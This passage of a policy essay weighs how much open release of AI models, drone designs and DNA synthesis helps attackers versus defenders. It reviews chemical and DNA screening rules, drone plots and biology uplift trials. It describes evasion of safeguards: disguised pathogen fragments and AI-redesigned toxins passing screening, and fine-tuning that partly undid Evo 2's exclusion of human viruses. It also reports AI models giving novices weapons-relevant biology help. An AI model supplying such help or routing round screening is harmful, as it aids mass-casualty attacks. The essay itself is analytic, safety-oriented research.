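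In Great Britain, private users need a Home Office licence and a photographic identity document to import, acquire, possess or use the controlled chemicals, according to the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* (2023). Northern Ireland follows the EU rules and does not recognise that licence, so a hobbyist who moves from Glasgow to Belfast has to apply again. Possessing a restricted chemical in Northern Ireland without the right licence can lead to two years in prison, according to the UK government's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner planned a bomb, so they may also prosecute people who didn't know the rules.

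Most households never notice the limits, but some hobbyists do. Model aircraft and radio-controlled cars with small combustion engines burn fuel that contains nitromethane, which the EU restricts above 16 per cent. Amateur chemists and people who etch metal at home use strong acids. If their country issues licences, these hobbyists can continue after filling in a form, paying a fee and passing a police check. If it doesn't, they have to use weaker products or give up the hobby.

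It is much harder to establish how many attacks these rules have prevented, because nobody can count the people who gave up on a bomb when they could not get the ingredients. An earlier EU regulation had applied since September 2014, before every attack listed by the Commission, so it did not stop them all. Officials also kept finding gaps. After the Manchester bombing, the UK government (2023) reviewed its policy on precursors and poisons as part of a wider inquiry into how it handled terrorism cases. A separate impact assessment (UK government, 2018) had already proposed moving sulphuric acid from the list of chemicals that sellers must report to the list that requires a licence.

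EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) lists a deadline of 2 February 2026 under the article that calls for an evaluation. A rise in suspicious-purchase reports would not by itself show that the rules work, because it could mean more plots or more careful shopkeepers. It would be more useful to know how many reports led to an investigation, how many of those investigations uncovered a real plot, and how many people with lawful hobbies were refused a licence.

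Implementation has also been slow. In November 2025, more than four years after the Regulation began to apply, the Northern Ireland Office (2025) was still proposing to replace references to the 2013 law with references to the 2019 one.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is harder to obtain than the sequence used to make it. Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many viruses, and anyone can copy them, but most laboratories rely on specialist companies to turn a sequence into DNA. A customer submits a string of letters representing DNA's four chemical units, called nucleotides, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories can now make DNA themselves with a benchtop machine.

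When a DNA supplier screens an order, its staff verify who the customer is, and its software compares each sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Vaccine researchers order such sequences too, so a match does not prove bad intent. Someone has to look into the customer's institution and purpose before the supplier ships, refuses or reports the order.

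American companies began screening nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the practice from government guidance in 2010 to a 2023 executive order that made screening a condition of federal research funding. A new president's order overrode it in mid-2025 and left the rules uncertain. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline.

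*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes the new system. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified;
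- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

New benchtop nucleic acid synthesizers must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) adds that health officials will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Until now, the government had mostly relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

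Europe is further behind. In its proposed Biotech Act, the European Commission describes national screening rules as divergent or absent. The Act would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, as well as a biosecurity advisory group, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. It is not yet law, and national governments were only beginning to discuss it in June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports.

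### How well the screening works

Tests of screening have had mixed results so far. Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024 that it had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past some screening software. The team worked only on computers and made no toxins. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

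Better software can fix the weakness Microsoft's team found, but the MIT result also reflects how carefully companies use the software they have. Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares screening tools on a more basic task, telling sequences of concern from harmless ones. A tool could do that well and still fail when someone deliberately tries to evade it, so NTI welcomes the plan for NIST to test both screeners and suppliers with mock attacks.

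Screening also has to keep up with the technology. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, accept that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because laboratories have become better at assembling DNA from short pieces. They add that AI agents may have made many current procedures inadequate without further patches. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has championed screening, which makes their admission somewhat more credible.

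Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 include more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose four in five suppliers screen, and each of those catches nine in ten dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28 per cent chance of getting the order (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If refusals have no other consequence, an attacker who tries three suppliers has about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will ship it (1 − 0.72³).

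Refusing an order is not enough, because the attacker can look for a more careless company. The first refusal has to lead to a report and an investigation before the attacker finds one. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the risk of being reported, so Monrad and colleagues want policies that keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof-of-concept DNA watermark from Google DeepMind that marks proteins designed by AI without spoiling their function. Suppliers could use the mark to recognise designs from a responsible developer's model. But someone running an open-weight model could leave it out, so suppliers could infer very little from a missing watermark.

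### Substitutes and suppliers outside the scheme

A chokepoint helps only if attackers have to go through it. If they cannot get one precursor, they may use another chemical, or attack with a truck instead. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. The new American rules do not cover those methods or the benchtop synthesis machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

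Supporters reply that substitutes are often worse for the attacker. A would-be bomber who uses a knife instead will usually kill fewer people, so a control can save lives even if the number of attacks stays the same. For DNA, they would add controls at more points. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids (small loops of DNA that laboratories copy and share). Adding controls would also answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about brittle systems, which would apply to DNA screening too if governments relied on it alone. But each added control means more checks for ordinary scientists, and some of the work has hardly begun. As far as Monrad and colleagues know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

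Suppliers outside the scheme are the more immediate problem. The American policy applies only to buyers with federal research money, so a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Esvelt hopes the rules will push suppliers to screen everyone, which the policy encourages but does not require. Suppliers that screen nobody can also operate from other countries.

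One remedy is to use access to the American market as leverage. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* makes the same case about Chinese suppliers. The argument is persuasive for large exporters but weaker for small companies that sell only at home. It is also weaker under the current policy than it would be under a law, because a foreign supplier that refuses to screen now loses only its federally funded American customers.

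Two bills in Congress could close much of the gap. NTI wants a combined version to cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the buyer is. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, notes that five Republicans and five Democrats signed a letter urging the White House to require it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announces an open letter with the same aim, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA.

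Those AI companies all support DNA screening, though they disagreed a month later over the letter on open weights. Self-interest may be part of the reason for their support, because the rules would apply to another industry and might ease the pressure to restrict models. DNA companies that already screen would benefit too, since their cheaper rivals would have to start. The agreement is still useful because a government can act on DNA screening without first settling the argument about open release.

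### Purely digital harm

Some attacks, such as writing scam emails with a downloaded model, require only a computer and an internet connection, which almost everybody has, so controls on chemicals or DNA don't apply. Chips and hosting services are possible chokepoints for large models, but much of this harm takes little computing power. Protection then has to come from the target or from services between the attacker and the target, such as email filters, banks and social networks.

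Toner proposes that defenders build the best available models into widely used security software before attackers can get the same abilities. That could work well for phones that update themselves. It is much harder for a water company whose equipment predates the internet, and she concedes that changing such companies' security practices may be extremely difficult. She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time to prepare, because attackers would have the model before anyone knew what it could do.

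### Time and money

Defences take time even when nearly everyone agrees on them. The American rules on DNA will take full effect in October 2027, more than two years after the order that called for them. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an adaptation buffer mainly helps governments that began preparing before the closed model appeared. This is a good argument for Toner's forecasts and for starting on the slowest defences first.

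Funding is the other constraint. NIST's duties under the new policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and the bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do quickly and doesn't know whether it will get the money. Esvelt expects university safety staff to face a heavy workload. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that oversight of DNA synthesis lacks the enforcement capacity to keep pace as technical barriers fall.

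Such budgets are easy to cut. Suppose a stockpile costs $100 million a year and would save $20 billion in a pandemic that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected saving is $200 million a year, twice the cost, but in 99 years out of 100 the government pays and sees no return. A finance minister who cancels the stockpile will probably be out of office before anyone needs it. Advice to adapt to open models is therefore incomplete if it leaves out who will pay and what happens if they don't. A developer who publishes a dangerous model on the assumption that governments will strengthen their defences is relying on money that may never be spent.

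Supporters have a good argument in biology, because many defences against biological attacks also work against natural disease. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for the next pandemic, whether natural or deliberate. That spending could pay for itself even if no AI model ever helped anyone make a pathogen. Measures that protect only against deliberate attacks, such as screening, are harder to justify that way. Their value depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much a published model would help them.

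## Does open release give attackers something new?

Much of the dispute over open release is about how much a published tool helps an attacker, which is a question of fact. One side argues that attackers already have what they need, since they can buy drones in shops and find laboratory methods through search engines. On this view, those who still fail probably lack money, patience or nerve, which a published tool doesn't provide. The other side argues that most would-be attackers fail because they lack skill, and that an AI model can now supply some of it. Giving people the tool should barely change what they can do if the first side is right, but should raise their success rate if the second is. The result of the added-harm formula depends on that increase.

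The type of evidence varies by field. There have been many incidents involving drones, but no experiments. Evidence on biology comes almost entirely from experiments, with hardly any incidents to study. Most of what is known about computer crime and ordinary violence comes from officials and AI companies.

### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Islamic State's use of drones is the best evidence that a shop-bought tool can give an attacker something new. *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how the group turned ordinary four-rotor camera drones into a small air force. The group used them to scout Tabqa Air Base in Syria before capturing it in 2014, and later to direct artillery, guide vehicle bombs and drop munitions. It also used the footage as propaganda. Hezbollah had flown drones over Israel as early as 2004, but those were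 supplied by Iran, whereas Islamic State had no state sponsor.

Islamic State's drones were finished consumer products with working autopilots, so the group did not depend on published flight code. Its success is much better evidence about what cheap goods can do for an attacker than about open release. The group also held territory and had thousands of fighters, who could practise and specialise. Hamas had similar advantages on 7 October 2023, when it used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its assault on Israel. Some of them knocked out surveillance equipment, which delayed the Israeli response. In both cases the drones made an organised force more dangerous, so neither shows what one person could do with the same equipment.

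### Domestic plots

For countries at peace, the Lowy Institute reports that the number of violent extremist plots involving drones has increased sharply over the past five years. It supports this with cases such as these:

| What the drone was for | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive attack, carried out | President Maduro of Venezuela, 2018; Prime Minister Al-Kadhimi of Iraq, 2021 | Both men survived |
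| Explosive attack, planned | Pentagon and US Capitol, 2011; Phoenix Pride parade and a Nashville power station, 2024; Belgian politicians, October 2025; Queensland, November 2025 | Authorities intervened first |
| Supply to Islamic State | A British PhD student with a 3D printer, 2023 | Arrest |
| Scouting | Christchurch mosques, 2019; one attempt on Donald Trump's life, 2024 | The attackers used guns |

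Both explosive attacks that went ahead failed, and military defectors had links to the one in Venezuela. Police stopped the planned ones, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. Christchurch was by far the deadliest case in the table, but the killer shot his victims. He used his drone to look at the mosques beforehand, which he could have done in other ways.

A drone helps an attacker most when the target has guards or a fence. In Baghdad it let the attackers bypass the prime minister's security on the ground. It helps much less against a parade, which an attacker can also reach with a car or a gun. The attacker also still needs an explosive, which is often harder to get than the drone. In Queensland the police found 20 kilograms of explosive material and homemade guns along with one drone-mounted bomb, and the seven people they arrested would have been dangerous without the drone.

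A rising count of drone plots is weak evidence that the danger is growing. Police find more plots when they look harder, and as drones become common, more offenders of every kind will own one. The count also misses undetected plots. The increase does suggest that extremists have become more interested in drones. In 2022 the FBI warned that it was tracking several drone plots in the United States.

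Open designs probably help most when someone builds or alters a drone, as the British student and the Nashville suspect did. The Lowy Institute worries particularly about 3D printing because printers are cheap and hobbyists share files that anyone can modify. It considers autonomous navigation much harder to achieve, since that requires advanced programming and somewhere to test. It also accepts that domestic extremists will not match what armies do with drones in Ukraine.

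### Washington and Leipzig

In June 2026, US prosecutors charged two more people over an alleged plot to attack a UFC (mixed martial arts) event at the White House with drones and snipers, according to *2 more suspects charged in multi-state White House UFC attack plot* (Soisson, 2026). The authorities thwarted the plot. A court has yet to test the charges, and even a conviction would leave open how much the drones would have added to the threat from the gunmen.

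On 4 August an airport employee found a drone carrying explosives by the south runway of Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany, according to the Associated Press' *Drone with explosives found at German airport* (2026). The drone was near a Ukrainian Antonov cargo aircraft used for military supplies. The Straits Times' *German investigators find third drone, explosives after failed airport attack, media say* (2026) reports that investigators suspect a second drone may have hit a DHL cargo plane. Ten days later they found a third drone west of the airport, with about 50 grams of what they believe is hexogen, a military explosive. The article also reports that security sources suspect Russian intelligence and that Moscow denies it.

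The federal prosecutor took over the investigation on suspicion of an attempted explosion and dangerous interference with air traffic, according to *Bundesanwaltschaft zieht Ermittlungen an sich* (2026). By early September investigators had reportedly identified two suspects.

If Russian intelligence was responsible, open release made little difference to what the attackers could do. A state service can build its own drones and get military explosives, though hobby parts might help it hide its role because they don't identify a particular army. If the attackers had no state backing, the case is much more worrying, because it would mean private individuals put a bomb beside a military supply plane at a working airport. Even then, the case would be evidence about open software only if investigators established what software the drones ran.

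It is well established that drones help organised groups at war, but lone extremists have so far shown more interest in drones than success in using them.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Biology has better evidence, because researchers can measure uplift directly by giving one group an AI model and another only the internet, then comparing how well each does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two early studies. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 improved accuracy on biological-threat tasks only slightly, if at all. An exercise by the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, and neither tested whether anyone could carry out the work.

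*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, that tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to an AI group or an internet-only group. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody gave them written methods or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

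The main measure was whether participants finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from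 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial's finding of no significant difference is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of that summer, but it cannot rule out a dangerous one. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation from the same counts shows that the results are consistent with AI raising the completion rate by up to six or seven percentage points. In the earlier invented pathogen example, a rise of half a percentage point added 500 deaths a year. The two figures are not interchangeable, because completing training tasks is far from completing an attack.

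The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project. It was harder in other ways. Participants could use the models only during their four-hour sessions, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong.

### Tests on screen and on paper

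AI made a much bigger difference on work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of security-relevant biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. For four of the task sets, the researchers had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices probably weren't getting the best answers the models could give.

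This study was smaller and less tightly controlled than Active Site's. Only ten people did most of the written questions, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. More importantly, correct answers about laboratory problems show that a novice with AI can get expert-level information, but not whether that novice could use it at the bench.

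A larger study, from Amazon, found no clear gain in biology even in written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model. The chemical, biological and radiological plans assumed a lone attacker with $7,500. The model improved only the radiological plans enough to count as a material gain.

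However, an improvement counted only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one, so a smaller gain in biology could have gone uncounted. The specialists were not impressed by the biological plans in any case. Even for those written with AI, the lower of their two panels' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6 per cent. Nobody carried out the plans to test these estimates.

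After finding the radiological gain, Amazon's researchers changed the model's training and updated the content filter around it. In repeat tests, the model stayed below their limits. Published weights would include the training change but not the filter.

The most worrying findings come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as the internet alone did, and that the institute checked this in a real laboratory. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. This second finding is harder to interpret than the protocol comparison, because some novices succeed without AI. In the Active Site trial,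 more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task experts had expected most of them to fail.

In October 2025 the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence on biological risk "limited and contested". By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought controlled studies suggested that AI gave substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but wanted larger studies to confirm it. That is a fair reading of the on-screen tests, but the evidence from laboratory work is still weaker.

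### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Novices did well on screen but poorly at the bench. The usual explanation is that they lacked the tacit knowledge Tucker described. If that is right, better models will help only slowly, because a chatbot cannot do the physical lab work.

The other possibility is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, reviewed the trial's chat records with RAND. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models were frequently wrong and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

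The pattern across the tasks supports SecureBio's explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on touch and judgement, and it went better than expected in both groups. Assembling DNA depends more on information about which pieces to choose, and it was one of the tasks where people got stuck. If tacit skill were the main barrier, the results should have been closer to the reverse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is not a reliable safeguard.

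SecureBio has campaigned on this danger, and no trial has yet shown that more accurate models make novices more successful. But its explanation is specific and fits the data. If it is right, a repeat of the trial with current models would find a larger effect. Any claim that the 2025 result proves AI cannot help with laboratory work is likely to become outdated quickly.

### What openness itself added

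None of these trials compared an open model with a closed one. The AI group in the Active Site trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what someone could do with an open model of the same ability and no safeguards. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, so models of roughly that general ability are now free to download. The result is a fairly good estimate of how much help the open models already released can give, but an underestimate for those released soon.

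The closed versions may not have been any safer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models kept their safeguards, yet 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. If a closed service provides the information anyway, publishing the weights gives a novice little extra. Several companies have since strengthened their safeguards. If the new safeguards work, open release now helps attackers more than it did, even if the open models haven't changed, because an attacker refused by a closed service can download an open model instead.

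### Specialised biological tools

Besides chatbots, scientists use AI tools that predict how proteins fold or design new proteins, and they usually share these tools openly, as they do other research software. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. A separate survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

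The first two percentages are based on a small number of tools. Chan and colleagues report that the surveyors found 1,107 tools in 76 countries but assessed only 57 of the most advanced in detail. Twenty-three per cent of 57 is 13 tools, and 61.5 per cent of 13 is eight. According to Bengio and colleagues, the rating also took account of how accessible a tool was, so open tools were more likely to score badly. Among the 57, the surveyors found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its openness. This offers little reassurance, because it means developers were not holding back the more dangerous tools.

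These tools would be more useful to an attacker trained in biology than to a novice like those in the chatbot trials. A trained biologist might work faster and have more approaches to choose from, but a better protein design is of little use to someone who cannot grow cells. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and then showed in a laboratory that it worked. However, scientists have used the models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these were viable.

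Outside researchers also partly undid a safeguard in Evo 2 after its release. The developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. The researchers trained the model further on 110 of these viruses, which gave it some ability in the area the developers had tried to exclude. The work required expertise, and the gain was small.

### What criminals and attackers have used

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all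 it had seen.

On that account, AI mainly increased the number of attempts, which adds harm even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to open release. Some attackers used resold access, and without open models others would probably have done the same, though they might have paid more and the developer could have cut them off. To measure the effect of openness, the agency would have to separate attacks that used downloaded models from those that used resold accounts.

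Violent attackers have consulted chatbots too. Police said the US soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already on the internet, along with warnings. Investigators said a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Neither case shows that the attacker would have failed without AI, since people have built bombs from books and websites for decades and it is unclear how much the chatbots' answers helped.

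In biology, the recorded cases involve trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research with worrying potential uses, and Anthropic blocked them. Scientists with laboratories are a more plausible threat than the novices in most trials, although research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose.

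Anthropic could find these cases because Claude runs on its own service. Developers have no similar record of how people use downloaded models, so public records will tend to overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models. For the same reason, a lack of known cases involving open models is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would give one group only the internet, a second group a leading open-weight model, and a third group a leading closed service with its normal safeguards. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the open model helps beyond what the internet provides. Comparing the last two would show how much of that help the safeguards would have prevented, which is what matters for a decision about release.

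If about 6.6 per cent of people finish without AI, as in the Active Site trial, a new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times as many as Active Site had. Easier tasks or more time would raise the completion rate and allow a smaller trial. Some participants should have a biology degree, since people with basic training can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Chan and colleagues want results reported separately for each level of expertise, because a model may help graduate students a lot even if it doesn't help beginners.

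Trials like Active Site's are limited more by a shortage of skilled staff than by money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place.

It would also help to agree beforehand on what result would change anyone's mind. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would matter for policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller figure makes sense if an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, but doubling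 that likelihood would still be very serious.

Incident records need more detail than they usually have. For an AI model, investigators should record its name and version, whether the attacker downloaded it or used a service, what the model provided, and whether the attacker had already found the same thing elsewhere. For a drone, they should record the airframe, the flight software and where the explosive came from. They should record foiled plots, failed attacks and successful attacks separately, and distinguish suspected state operations from all others. With a few years of such records, analysts could tell whether open tools appear more often in attacks that succeed or are just used in more attacks overall.

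METR proposes laboratory trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. It limits this proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, since a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model if a trial reveals a problem. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to finish before the developer published the weights.

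## Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

A release that gives attackers something new may still do more good than harm, because defenders can use it too. A company can fix a flaw in its software once someone has described it, and vaccine researchers learn from the same papers as people who want to spread disease. Which side gains more depends on the field.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

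*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much publishing research promotes misuse with how much it helps prevent it. The paper leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so research that does more to promote misuse than to prevent it may still be worth publishing.

Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on what each would have known anyway. If attackers can work something out for themselves, or get it from other attackers, publishing it changes little. The same is true of defenders. A large technology company with its own AI researchers may learn nothing from a paper, and a warning is useless if everyone already knows about the danger.

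Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this should not count, because everyone could use the same excuse. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This test is stricter than the one used by several AI companies, which judge marginal risk by comparison with rivals. It suits a field that can coordinate, but a developer who follows it while everyone else publishes gives up the benefits of release and may prevent very little harm.

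Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers also depends on who can apply the knowledge. A paper may contain everything an attacker needs, or only one of many steps. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, since a fraudster who knows how a fraud detector is designed can learn what to avoid. Attack knowledge sometimes cannot be turned into a defence, as with a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a better bunker.

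The remaining factors concern only defenders: how many people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He wrote that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Every building would have had to do that separately, whereas a software fix can reach millions of machines over the internet.

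### The Goldilocks zone

Publication helps some attackers much more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of work but could not have produced it. A simple product captures the idea:

gain from publication = chance of being able to use the work × chance of not having it otherwise

With invented figures, it gives:

| Attacker | Can use it | Would not otherwise have it | Gain |
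|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Science graduate | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| State laboratory | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Publishing research can be risky even if a hostile government could do the same work itself. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider all potential wrongdoers, including the many with less talent and computing power.

The zone also depends on what people publish. A scientific insight mainly helps people who were already close to it, code helps the less skilled, and trained model weights help people who could not afford the training. With ready-made attack code, some software flaws take almost no expertise to exploit. A chatbot that explains a difficult method could extend the zone towards beginners in the same way. The uplift trials in biology are meant to measure this effect.

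### The dispute over GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released a small version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails.

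OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public only once a patch is ready. The closest equivalent to a patch for GPT-2 was a program that could detect its output. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, and its own caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. If one online post in 100 is machine-written and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it would wrongly flag about five human posts for every machine-written one it caught.

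OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security, but to argue for openness. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for release in terms of "zero-day" flaws, which attackers exploit before a fix exists. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it believed defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and should be published for that reason. Others supported OpenAI, as in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

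Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often work for software. They object that attacks that use AI tend to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Warning the public about fake text doesn't solve the problem either, because readers who learn to distrust everything will also distrust what is true. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

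OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers working with OpenAI had trained the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

Five years later, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, reviewed it in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and with less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI had missed, cheap low-grade content written for money. Misuse grew once chatbots became simple to use, as the Goldilocks idea predicts. Clark suspects that the staged release even backfired, because it made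 other researchers want to prove OpenAI wrong by copying the model.

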